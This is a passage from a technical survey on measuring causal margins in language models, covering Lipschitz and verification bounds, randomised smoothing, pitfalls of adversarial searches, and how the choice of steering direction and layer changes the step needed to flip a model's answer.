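To show that a margin is large, an experimenter must prove that no step below some length flips the answer. The simplest proof uses a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that a step $\delta$ never changes the gap by more than $L\|\delta\|$. A gap of $g$ then can't close within a distance of $g/L$. *WARP* (2026), a method for repairing text classifiers by editing the weights of one inner layer, gives such a guarantee around each repaired representation. The radius is the enforced gap divided by twice the product of the norms of the two weight matrices involved.

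Such products grow quickly with depth. If each of 30 layers can at most triple the length of a change, the bound for all 30 together is $3^{30}$, or about $2 \times 10^{14}$. The guaranteed radius for a gap of 3 would be about $10^{-14}$. The true sensitivity is far lower, since no single change can be the worst case for every layer at once.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to keep the Lipschitz bound small. A 145-million-parameter model with a bound below 10 predicted 21 per cent of tokens correctly on internet text. To match an ordinary model's 39.4 per cent, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$, which makes the guaranteed radius too small to be useful. *BlockCert* (2025) proves bounds for a few MLP layers of TinyLlama, but has to assume the Lipschitz property for whole blocks of existing models.

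Verification methods get tighter bounds by considering only states near the one of interest. For every layer, they enclose each output between two linear functions of the input. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) gives the result for a change of size up to $\epsilon$ in a word's embedding $X$. Applied to the gap, and with size measured as Euclidean length, the lower bound is

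$$w^\top X + b - \epsilon\,\|w\|,$$

where $w$ and $b$ summarise all the layers below. If this number is positive, no change of that size can flip the answer. With fixed $w$ and $b$, the guaranteed radius would be $(w^\top X + b)/\|w\|$, the same form as the exact answer at the last layer. In practice, $w$ and $b$ depend on $\epsilon$, because the linear functions must lie further apart to enclose a larger region, so the experimenter has to search for the largest $\epsilon$ that still passes.

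Such a test may fail because the model is fragile or because the bound is loose. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies this problem for single attention heads, which compare a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it can attend to. It proves that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, even with two tokens, if the query can change and each entry of the tokens can vary within its own range. If the query is fixed, the exact worst case can be computed efficiently. This covers the first attention layer above a change to an earlier token, because the last token's query at that layer has not yet changed.

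For the general case, Ataei derived a bound whose error shrinks with the square of the perturbation's size. On the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, this bound was typically 4 to 20 times tighter than CROWN, a standard method based on linear enclosures. Ataei's bound applies to the output of one head at a time, so it doesn't yet give a margin for the model's answer.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) went through more layers but tested the easier question of which token a head attends to most. They allowed every entry of every token's embedding in GPT-2 to change by up to 0.001 or 0.002, which is 3 to 7 per cent of the change needed to reach the nearest other token. In GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), they certified that the most-attended token would stay the same in 41.1 per cent of cases, while random sampling and gradient attacks found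 no counterexample in 90.9 per cent. If the certificates are valid, the true share of cases where it cannot change lies between these figures. Each sample took about 2,700 seconds. Beyond the first layer, the method relies on an error term estimated by sampling and multiplied by a safety factor, so those results are weaker than a full proof.

The result was more useful in the first layer, where the bounds are fully analytical. Zhang and colleagues tested two heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier researchers had labelled as detectors of repeated names, using 60 sentences with a repeated name. They proved that changes of up to 0.0005 per entry could not alter which token received the most attention in all 60 sentences for one head, but in only one sentence for the other.

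Randomised smoothing does not require analysing the layers. The experimenter adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the state many times and takes the most frequent answer. If that answer has probability $p$ under the noise, a standard theorem guarantees that no shift of the state shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the most frequent answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $p = 0.9$, this distance is $1.28\sigma$. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original model, and because $p is an estimate, it holds only at a chosen confidence level. With 1,000 noisy runs, the distance guaranteed at 99.9 per cent confidence is at most about $2.46\sigma$, even if every run gives the same answer.

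The method works for a network of any size, but it uses noise in random directions to rule out a flip in the worst one, and that noise becomes very long in a high-dimensional space. To guarantee a radius of 2.0 at $p = 0.9$, $\sigma$ must be 1.56. In 4,096 dimensions, noise of that strength has a typical length of 100, while the normalised state in the earlier example has a length of 64. The model would have to give the same answer nine times in ten under noise longer than the state itself.

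None of these radii covers a change of wording, because such a change has no Euclidean length. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a convolutional text classifier whose guarantee is instead measured in the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced.

An experimenter can compute the margin exactly at the last layer of a large language model. At earlier layers, the available lower bounds are usually too small to be informative, so the accuracy of a measured margin depends on the quality of the search.

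### How searches fail

One reason gradients can vanish is that the search uses cross-entropy as its loss, which makes the gradient shrink as the model becomes confident. At a probability of 0.999999, the gradient is about a million times smaller than when the model is very unsure. Pintor and colleagues use the difference between logits instead, partly to avoid this.

On an activation plateau, the gradient of the logit gap is small, so a straight-line estimate, which divides the gap by the gradient norm, can greatly overestimate the distance to the flip. In the invented sweep from the previous section, it puts the flip at 60, when the actual flip occurs below 6.5. DeepFool's first step along that direction would land among the garbled outputs and probably count as a success. An estimated distance larger than the state norm is a warning sign. Capping the length of each step prevents this overshoot,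 and scanning back along the line can recover the earlier flip.

Gradients also fade when they pass back through several generated words. Khorasani and colleagues extended HDMI to change earlier words to fit a later edit. In a sentence about a boy who "took his own bag", they asked for "her" in place of "his". The method made that change, and the next sentence began with "She", but the subject of the edited sentence was still "the boy".

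A search that has stopped at a local minimum looks the same as one that has found the true minimum. The experimenter can check for this by repeating the search from several random starting points and targeting several rival answers in turn. If the step lengths vary widely, the shortest is still a valid upper bound on the minimum, but a shorter step probably exists. Similar lengths are weaker evidence that the search has found the minimum, because every run may have missed the same shorter step.

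Stopping a search too early can produce a false finding. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) tested networks with low-precision weights using the Carlini–Wagner attack. After 10 to 100 iterations, training on adversarial examples seemed to have made the binary network considerably more robust, but by 1,000 iterations the benefit was within random error. An experimenter should therefore plot the size of the smallest step found that flips the answer against the number of iterations, and continue until the curve is flat.

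A search without a limit on length should almost always find some flip. The ART version of DeepFool failed on 15 per cent of images in the AttackBench tests, which suggests a fault in the search or its settings. When a search failed, Mickisch and colleagues added noise to the image and tried again. An experimenter who does this to find a margin must measure the step from the original state, so that its length includes the noise. At the last layer, the experimenter can also check the search against the exact formula, and a mismatch there means the search has a bug.

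Low-precision arithmetic can round away small changes. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart. A step of length 0.2, spread evenly over 4,096 entries, changes each one by about 0.003. Adding that to an entry stored as exactly 1 leaves it at 1 after rounding. Logits between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart in the same format, so two tokens can tie exactly and a meaningless detail can decide between them. Signs of rounding problems include exact ties, a gap between logits that changes in jumps, and an answer that depends on which other prompts are processed in the same batch. Running the search in 32-bit arithmetic avoids most of these problems, but the experimenter should then confirm the flip in the model's usual format.

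A search may also succeed by reaching a state that the model would never produce. Khorasani and colleagues ran into a related problem when they fed their model weighted averages of word embeddings instead of single words. The text soon stopped being fluent, even without any other intervention. To detect such a state, the experimenter can measure its norm and its distance to the nearest real states, and compare both with the values for ordinary states at the same layer. The experimenter can also let the model continue writing to see whether the text stays coherent.

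Another check is to extend the step by perhaps 10 or 20 per cent, add a little random noise to the resulting state, and see whether the new answer survives. The extension is needed because noise will return a state exactly on the boundary to the original answer about half the time, regardless of what lies beyond the boundary. Mickisch and colleagues cite earlier work on images in which such noise rarely changed the label of an ordinary image but often changed that of an adversarial one. A flip that fails these checks still counts towards the causal margin, because the definition allows any state. However, it is weak evidence of how close the model was to giving the other answer on real text. To measure that, the experimenter should restrict the search to directions in which real states differ.

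## How the choice of direction changes the result

Flipping a model's answer usually takes a longer step along a steering vector than along the worst-case direction, which is the direction of the smallest step that flips the answer. If the boundary between the two answers is flat, the angle between the two directions determines how much longer the step must be.

### Flat boundaries

As before, let $g$ be the logit gap to a rival, and let a step $\delta$ close it by $w^\top\delta$, so that the smallest step points along $w$ and has length $r = g/\|w\|$. A step of length $\alpha$ along a unit vector at an angle $\theta$ to $w$ closes the gap by $\alpha\|w\|\cos\theta$. Setting this equal to $g$ gives

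$$\alpha = \frac{g}{\|w\|\cos\theta} = \frac{r}{\cos\theta}.$$

If $r$ is 2.0, the experimenter needs a length of 11.5 at 80 degrees and 115 at 89 degrees. At 90 degrees or more, no length is enough.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to $w$. The cosine between $w$ and a random direction in $d$ dimensions is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 1/64 for $d = 4{,}096$. If the experimenter tries both signs, only the size of the cosine matters. Its median is 0.67/64, or 0.0105, so the median length needed to reach the boundary is about 190. The middle half of random lines need between 111 and 402. The median is a better figure to report than the mean, which is infinite because some lines run almost parallel to the boundary. With only one sign, half of all random directions would lead away from the boundary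 and never cause a flip.

Searching within a random subspace finds a much shorter step than following a single random line. If the subspace has $m$ dimensions, the projection of $w$ onto it keeps about $m/d$ of the squared length of $w$, and the shortest step that works within the subspace follows that projection. Fawzi and colleagues proved that this step has a length of about $\sqrt{d/m}\;r$. For $m = 41$, which is 1 per cent of the dimensions, the length is about 20, and usually between 18 and 23. This is about ten times the minimum, compared with 95 times for the median random line.

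These figures assume a single rival token, but every other token in the vocabulary is a rival. A random line may cross a more distant token's boundary first because it points more directly at that boundary. Suppose that, besides the rival at a distance of 2.0, there are 100 others at 4.0 in unrelated directions. The smallest step is still 2.0, but the median length along a random line falls from 190 to about 90. In real models, the same number of rivals would reduce the median less, because the current token's row in the unembedding matrix contributes to all of their directions and makes them overlap.

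The theorem also weakens as the number of rival tokens grows. With 100,000 tokens, it guarantees only that, with 98 per cent probability, the best step in the 41-dimensional subspace is at least 11.5.

Fawzi and colleagues extended the result to curved boundaries, provided that they do not bend too much. They define the curvature $\kappa$ through the largest ball that can touch the boundary at its most sharply bent point without crossing it, and $\kappa$ is one divided by that ball's radius. For every nearby rival, at distance $r_k$, they require

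$$\kappa\, r_k \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{d},$$

where $\zeta$ is a constant of at least 1 that depends on $m$ and on the accepted risk of failure. In the example, the ball around the nearest boundary must have a radius of at least 1,000, over 15 times the length of the normalised state (64). For a single random line the condition is far stricter still.

On four image classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues searched random subspaces with a hundredth of the dimensions and found steps that were on average 1.04 to 1.10 times as long as predicted. They could not measure the full curvature of the boundaries, but two-dimensional slices looked nearly flat.

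Llama and Qwen models meet the condition exactly at the last layer, but activation plateaus make it doubtful at earlier ones.

A contrastive direction can also point away from the flip. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that the usual contrastive vector pushed behaviour the wrong way at most layers on three of four tasks. If the boundary is flat, such a vector is more than 90 degrees from the worst-case direction, and only adding its negative can reach the boundary. The paper measures how sharply behaviour changes when the steering vector changes slightly, and reports that removing the most sensitive directions from the vector makes steering more robust.

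### Single directions and mixtures

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether models treat some directions specially by comparing a mixture of two equally good perpendicular directions with each direction alone.

They took the last-token state at layer 2 for 30 short snippets of web text, rotated it towards a chosen direction while keeping its norm constant, and measured how far the state at the second-to-last layer moved. Small rotations had almost no effect because of the activation plateau. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which the median movement exceeds a threshold they set at half the peak response of the less responsive direction in each pair. This angle marks a change in the internal state, not a flip in the answer, although the results were similar when they measured the KL divergence of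 the output instead.

Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the plateau-breaking angles of the two directions. A mixture points at an angle $\varphi$ between them, with 0 degrees for the first direction alone and 90 degrees for the second alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the mixture's plateau-breaking angle $\alpha$ with

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

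For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, $\varphi$ is 45 degrees and $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2$, so the equation reduces to

$$\frac{\sin\alpha}{\sin\alpha_1} = 2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$ the ratio is 0.71. A flat boundary between two answers gives this ratio because each half of the mixture closes part of the same gap. At $p = 2$ the ratio is 1, which is the natural baseline for a response measured as a distance, since the squares of two perpendicular movements add. When $p$ is above 2, the mixture needs a larger rotation than either direction alone. At $p = 2.4$ the ratio is 1.06, so if each direction breaks the plateau at 20 degrees, the mixture breaks it at 21.2 degrees.

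The table gives the exponents for Gemma-2-9B. Its last column converts each median into the extra sine that an even mixture needs.

| Type of direction | Mean exponent (95% interval) | Median | Extra sine for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder, most active features | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
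| Average difference between random texts | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |

MELBO searches for directions that have a large effect on later layers, without using labelled examples. Principal components are the directions along which states vary most. The contrastive directions covered 33 concepts, including gender, wealth, natural languages and programming languages. The researchers repeated the contrastive test in five other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families, and with different layers, thresholds and kinds of text. The mean exponent was always between 2.24 and 2.63.

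The researchers had predicted an exponent above 2 from the theory of superposition, which holds that a model represents more features (concepts with their own directions) than it has dimensions. The features' directions therefore overlap, and each active feature interferes slightly with the others. To compute reliably, the model has to suppress this interference while still responding to real features, which the researchers call feature-specific error correction. A response with exponent 2 can single out at most as many directions as there are dimensions, which would be too few to cover all the features.

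Two further experiments support this reading. When the researchers gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true feature directions and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones. The contrastive exponents may therefore be too low because the contrastive directions only approximate the true feature directions.

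But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the plateaus could also come from a general robustness to small changes, unrelated to superposition. They also searched for directions with a high exponent and found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so a high exponent is not enough to identify a feature.

The size of a causal margin depends far more on which direction is chosen than on whether it is a single direction or a mixture. Sensitivity, measured by KL divergence, varied by a factor of up to about 70 across the directions in the study. The researchers first tried one threshold for all directions, but the least sensitive never reached it and the most sensitive crossed it after a tiny rotation. Studies that apply one dose to every direction have the same problem.

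### Contrastive and autoencoder directions

The formula divides each direction's contribution by the sine of that direction's plateau-breaking angle, so the exponent does not measure how sensitive a direction is. This explains an apparent conflict about sparse autoencoders.

In earlier experiments on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, contrastive directions broke the plateau at much smaller angles than autoencoder directions did. The contrastive directions led from English to Mandarin, from Python to Haskell and from male to female. The autoencoder directions mostly behaved like random ones, and it made little difference whether their features were active on the English prompt, active on Mandarin text or picked at random. The internal response along the contrastive direction also corresponded to a change in the output. In Qwen3, the share of Mandarin tokens peaked at about 80 per cent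 after a rotation of roughly 20 degrees, close to the angle where the internal response peaked.

An exponent of 2.2 for autoencoder directions is compatible with this result. Suppose, with invented angles, that two contrastive directions each break the plateau at 20 degrees and two autoencoder directions each break it at 60 degrees. The sine of the angle is then about 2.5 times as large for the autoencoder directions. If an even mixture of the two autoencoder directions breaks the plateau at 63 degrees, their exponent is still about 2.2. The model can therefore be less sensitive to autoencoder directions than to contrastive ones, yet more sensitive to each autoencoder direction than to a mixture of two.

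The samples also differed. The exponent for autoencoders comes only from Gemma, using the 33 features most active across 10,000 text snippets, while the earlier comparison used features chosen for particular prompts. Neither result rules out an autoencoder feature that flips a particular answer efficiently.

### Three directions to the same refusal

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found such a feature in Qwen3-1.7B. When asked about facts it has not learned, this model sometimes refuses to answer, usually with a sentence that begins "As of my knowledge cutoff", and sometimes confabulates, confidently giving a wrong answer. Kazei tried to turn confabulations into refusals by adding a vector once, at the last token of the prompt, between the final layer and the final normalisation.

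Kazei obtained the direction in three ways. The first was the weight vector of a probe that separates refusals from wrong answers. The second was the direction of a single autoencoder feature associated with the word "as". The third was a vector optimised directly to make the opening words of a refusal as likely as possible. The table shows how often the most likely first token became one of these opening words on 201 questions that the optimisation had not used. Doses are fractions of the average state norm.

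| Direction | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 17% | 22% | 29% | 35% | 45% | 92% |
| Autoencoder feature | 27% | 40% | 64% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Optimised | 34% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a dose of 0.21, the optimised direction flips nearly all of these answers, but an experimenter who tried only the probe direction might conclude that most of them were hard to flip.

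The cosine rule should hold approximately here, at the end of the network. The optimised direction has a cosine of 0.64 with the autoencoder feature and 0.22 with the probe direction. If the optimised direction were the worst case for every question, the feature would need 1.6 times as large a dose and the probe 4.5 times. By linear interpolation in the table, the answers to half the questions open with a refusal at a dose of 0.11 for the optimised direction, 0.16 for the feature and 0.51 for the probe, so the feature needs about 1.5 times the optimised direction's dose and the probe about 4.7 times.

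This close agreement is partly luck. The optimised vector is a compromise across many questions, and any of several opening words counted as a success. In a separate test on 30 questions, the probe direction already reached 50 per cent at a dose of 0.3.

The choice of direction changed the dose needed to flip the first token, but hardly changed how often that flip led to a refusal. At a dose of about 0.9, between 27 and 30 per cent of the wrong answers became refusals, according to a judge model, whichever of the three directions Kazei used. In the other cases, the model typically began with "As of 2024" and then still gave a wrong answer. Forcing the model to begin with "As", without changing its state, produced refusals in 37 per cent of cases.

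Kazei also tested three random directions and a probe trained on shuffled labels at the same doses. After a push of 0.3 state norms against refusal, 29 or 30 of 30 refusals remained with these controls, compared with 6 to 12 with the real directions. But at 1.2 state norms, one random direction turned 16 of the 30 refusals into wrong answers. Kazei therefore recommends doses no larger than the state norm.

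Random directions can still cause refusals. On questions the model had answered wrongly, they produced refusal openings in up to 40 per cent of cases at doses of 0.3 to 0.9, compared with 10 per cent without a push. They produced responses judged to be refusals in up to 13 per cent of cases. In Gemma 2 2B, two random directions turned 3 to 20 per cent of wrong answers into refusals at doses below the state norm, while the real direction turned 30 to 40 per cent. The difference was clearest at the lower dose of 0.31, where the random directions turned 3 to 7 per cent and the real one turned 30 per cent.

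These random effects are surprisingly large for a single flat boundary. Qwen3-1.7B has 2,048 dimensions, so a typical random line should need about 67 times the smallest step that reaches the boundary. If the optimised direction's dose of 0.11 is close to that minimum, a random line would need about seven state norms. Many rival tokens shorten this distance, especially for a push away from refusal, where almost any other first token counts as a success.

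### Controls for a claim about direction

The basic way to test whether direction matters is to compare the steering vector with control vectors of equal length at the same layer and token positions, as Shih and colleagues did. To measure a causal margin, the experimenter should search along each control vector in both the positive and negative directions, up to the same maximum dose.

Raj made this comparison at 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, with 20 random directions of equal length for each. The contrastive directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the random ones had an average effect near zero. A random direction is about as likely to lower the probability as to raise it, so the average can be near zero even when individual effects are large. Raj therefore checked whether each contrastive direction's effect exceeded the 97.5th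 percentile of the effects of its own random controls.

The number of controls matters because a direction that is no better than its controls would still beat all of them a quarter of the time if there were only three. With 19 controls, that chance falls to one in twenty.

Equal length is not enough if the controls point where real states hardly vary. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, studied noise with an arbitrary covariance matrix $\Sigma$, scaled so that its variances add up to 1. For a flat boundary, the noise has to be longer than the smallest step by a factor of about

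$$\frac{\|w\|}{\|\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\|}.$$

If the noise is equally strong in all directions, this factor is $\sqrt{d}$. If its variance along $w$ is ten times the average, the factor is divided by $\sqrt{10}$, and the median length in the earlier example falls from 190 to about 60. A contrastive direction comes from differences between real states, so it tends to point in directions along which states vary a lot. It could therefore flip the result at a shorter length than evenly spread random directions, even if it is unrelated to its concept.

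A 2024 report from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that moving one real state towards another changed the output after a smaller step than moving it in a random direction. But the direction towards the target is the target state minus the original, so part of the step removes what was already there. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) points out that this makes the comparison unfair, and instead uses the difference between two other states. These can be real states or artificial ones with the same mean and covariance as real ones.

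Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also included random-text directions in their table. They made these by averaging 30 differences between randomly paired texts, just as they averaged differences between matched prompts to make a contrastive direction. These controls have the covariance of real states and differ from the contrastive directions only in that the pairs share no concept. Their median exponent of 2.02 is therefore better evidence that the concept matters than the same value for evenly spread random directions.

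Shuffling the labels keeps even more of the original procedure. The experimenter uses the same pairs of prompts but reverses the sign of each pair's difference with probability one half before averaging. In Raj's experiments, directions made this way also had an average effect near zero.

Such a direction can still resemble the real one. Suppose each difference consists of a shared vector $\mu$ plus unrelated noise. After random reversals of $n$ pairs, the shared part and the noise both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so adding pairs does not remove the resemblance. If the noise in each difference is as long as $\mu$, about 28 per cent of shuffled directions have a cosine of at least 0.5 with $\mu$. *SteerCheck* (2026), a study of how to audit steering experiments, measured 25.3 per cent. By symmetry, about as many should have a cosine of $-0.5$ or lower.

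Shuffled directions can flip answers because they contain part of the real direction, which makes the real one look less special than it is. Experimenters should report each shuffled direction's cosine with the real direction alongside its flip rate. Random directions can also have a sizeable effect. In *SteerCheck*, evenly spread random directions produced on average 26.5 per cent of the real directions' effect when the two were matched by off-target KL divergence.

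## How the choice of layer changes the result

A vector that flips an answer when added at layer 54 may do almost nothing at layer 40. The norm of the state also varies by layer, so the layer where the smallest vector can flip the answer may not be the layer where the required vector is smallest relative to the state.

### The state grows with depth

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the sum usually gets longer. The sum of sixty-four vectors of length 10 has length 80 if they are all perpendicular to each other and 640 if they all point the same way. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that layer outputs point in roughly the same direction early in training, when the length of the sum can grow almost in proportion to the number of layers.

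In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023) found that the state norm grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. A vector with 20 per cent of the state norm at layer 5 therefore has only about 4 per cent of it at layer 41. The post's tentative explanation is that, because layers read a normalised state, it is hard for them to cancel old information exactly but easy to outweigh it by writing new information at a slightly larger scale.

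The growth in norms varies between models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that norms grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 Small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B over the layers it analysed. The 2023 post found that norms fell in some models from the research group EleutherAI. Experimenters therefore have to measure the norms of the model they are using.

A calculation with two layers shows how growth can reverse a ranking. Suppose that the state norm is 50 at an early layer and 200 at a late one, and that a push of length 20 at the late layer flips the answer. A push at the early layer has to pass through the layers in between. Let $a$ be the length of useful push that arrives at the late layer for each unit added at the early one. The early margin is then $20/a$:

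| $a$ | Early margin | Share of early norm | Late margin | Share of late norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 80% | 20 | 10% |
| 1 | 20 | 40% | 20 | 10% |
| 2 | 10 | 20% | 20 | 10% |
| 8 | 2.5 | 5% | 20 | 10% |

At $a = 2$, the early layer needs half the length but twice the share of the norm. In general, with norms $n_1$ and $n_2$ and margins $m_1$ and $m_2$,

$$\frac{m_1}{n_1} = \frac{n_2/n_1}{a}\cdot\frac{m_2}{n_2}.$$

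The early layer has the smaller absolute margin if $a$ is above 1, but it has the smaller relative margin only if $a$ is above $n_2/n_1$, which is 4 here. If $a$ is between 1 and 4, the absolute and relative margins rank the layers in opposite orders.

### Damping and amplification

Adding the vector changes the outputs of the later layers, and the change depends on the vector's direction. If those outputs stayed the same, the residual stream would carry the vector forward unchanged and $a$ would be 1.

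In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer's output partly opposed the previous layer's in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, so if the two outputs are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the network. Using derivatives, the researchers also found a set of directions in which the next layer completely cancelled a change, and a smaller set in which it reinforced the change. They suggest that this cancellation helps explain why steering needs such large vectors.

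Several layers that each amplify a small change need not amplify it much together. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found that training makes each layer of Pythia models amplify small changes more, but the directions they amplify most become less aligned from one layer to the next. Suppose two layers each triple changes along one direction and leave perpendicular directions unchanged. A change can grow ninefold if both layers triple the same direction, but at most threefold if the two directions are perpendicular.

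Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, followed an early change almost to the end of the network. Guda collected the last-token states of ten instruction-tuned models on 224 short questions, removed the part of each state along the predicted token's row of the unembedding, and found the few directions in which the states still differed most across prompts. About an eighth of the way through each model, Guda rotated the part of the state in the subspace they span by about 102 degrees on average.

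By the second-to-last layer, that part was 0.2 to 1.7 degrees from its original direction in the seven dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The other three are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. In these, the angle was 1.8 to 4.7 degrees, and it reached about 30 degrees in GPT-OSS 120B on a more varied set of prompts.

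The repair was specific to this small part of the state. After the rotation, the predictions differed from the originals by an average KL divergence of 0.052, well below the 0.20 needed to make "is" and "are" equally likely in Schiffman's sentence. But when Guda scrambled the direction of the state's component in the thousands of remaining dimensions, roughly preserving its length, the average divergence was 2.8. An early layer can have a very large margin in one set of directions and a modest one in another. The angle measures only the rotated part, so some of the change may have survived elsewhere in the state.

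### Reaching other tokens

A change at one token can affect later tokens only through attention in the layers above it, and few of those layers remain after a late intervention. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this on maths problems in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer for every token up to a chosen point and recorded how much the computation at the following tokens changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on the following tokens, except for a few layers at the top. At each position, though, the late layers were about as important as the early ones for predicting the next token.

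They also replaced individual tokens' states in Llama 3.1 8B with an uninformative average. On an arithmetic question, this changed the answer in the first half of the network but had little effect in the second half, because later positions had already received the information they used from those tokens. This fits Hao and Linzen's finding that changing the subject's state had no effect in BERT's last three layers.

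At a late layer, the causal margin can be infinite at the subject's tokens and small at the last token of the prompt. The margin also depends on which outcome is measured, because a late push on a single token can flip the next word but influences the rest of a written answer mainly through that word.

### Equal steps at six layers

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, compared six of the 64 layers in Qwen3-32B using steps of equal absolute length. They took 72 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly in the original wording but got wrong when reworded. At the last token of the prompt, they moved the model's internal state on the reworded question towards its state on the original. For each question, the step at all six layers was half the distance between the two states at the layer where they were closest, which was always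 layer 40.

The outcome was the gap between the correct option's logit and that of the strongest wrong option:

| Layer | 40 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in the gap | 0.023 | 0.038 | 0.155 | 0.269 | 0.465 | 0.417 |

An intervention of the same length had 20 times as much effect at layer 54 as at layer 40. The largest increase between neighbouring tested layers was 0.196, from layer 52 to layer 54 (95 per cent interval 0.143 to 0.258), and it appeared for all six kinds of rewording. The effect was 0.049 smaller at layer 56 than at layer 54 (interval 0.007 to 0.096), so it does not keep rising towards the output.

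Growth in the state's norm cannot explain why the step had more effect at layer 54 than at layer 40. If the norm rises between those layers, the step was a smaller fraction of the state at layer 54. Layer 54's lead over layer 56 is less certain. If the gain is proportional to the step length, and the norm is more than about 12 per cent larger at layer 56 than at layer 54, then layer 56 has the larger effect for a step that is the same fraction of the norm.

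Hu and colleagues fixed the step and measured the change in the logits, so these numbers are not causal margins. The step was small by design, and few answers flipped. The number of flips did not differ significantly between layers. In another test on the same 72 questions, moving the state at layer 54 halfway to the original raised the gap by 2.153 and corrected 51.4 per cent of the answers. If the response is roughly linear, the equal-length step covered only about a tenth of the distance at that layer. To rank layers by causal margin, an experimenter would have to lengthen the step at each layer until the answer flipped. A layer that hardly responds to a small step might respond strongly to a longer one.

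Each layer has its own difference between the two states, so the experiment changed the direction as well as the layer. The answer is especially sensitive to this correction at layer 54, but that doesn't mean the model itself corrects such errors there. Hu and colleagues had already singled out layers 52 to 54 in a predictive analysis of the same benchmark, so the result is not an independent confirmation on new questions.

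### Plateaus before the flip

Small pushes at early layers often barely change the output because of the activation plateau. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, studied how depth affects the plateau in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They took pairs of texts that differ only in the last word, gradually moved the state at that word from one text's value to the other's, and measured where the resulting activations lay between the two originals.

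For some pairs of texts, the output changed steadily. For others, it stayed close to the first text's output, switched abruptly, and then stayed close to the second's. Changing an earlier layer made these plateaus flatter and the switch sharper. The switch was also sharper when there were more layers between the change and the measurement. With that number held fixed, changing an early layer sharpened the switch somewhat more than changing a late one.

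Freezing the MLP outputs at their average over all the steps removed the plateaus, but freezing the attention outputs had little effect. The plateaus also survived in a version of the model without layer normalisation. They do not depend on cancellation between neighbouring layers, because Patrawala and colleagues found no such cancellation in GPT-2.

Depth had the same effect in Gemma-2-9B. When researchers rotated its states from English towards Mandarin, the plateau was stronger at layer 2 than at layer 8.

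A plateau can widen without the causal margin growing. Suppose each layer takes a state that is a fraction $x$ of the way from text A to text B and moves it to $3x^2 - 2x^3$ of the way. This pulls states in the first half towards A and states in the second half towards B. With one layer above the intervention, the intervention has to move the state 20 per cent of the way to B for the output to move 10 per cent. With five layers, it has to move the state 43 per cent of the way. In both cases, the output switches from A to B when the state is 50 per cent of the way.

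In this example, adding layers widens the plateau but does not move the flip. The wider plateau makes straight-line estimates of the margin less reliable. Real layers may not be symmetrical in this way.

### Sensitivity, patching and repair

To save computation, an experimenter might look for the smallest margin only where some other diagnostic peaks. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, tested whether three such diagnostics agree. They gave five models of 3.8 to 9 billion parameters questions with typos, scanning errors, homophones and similar damage, and measured three things by layer:

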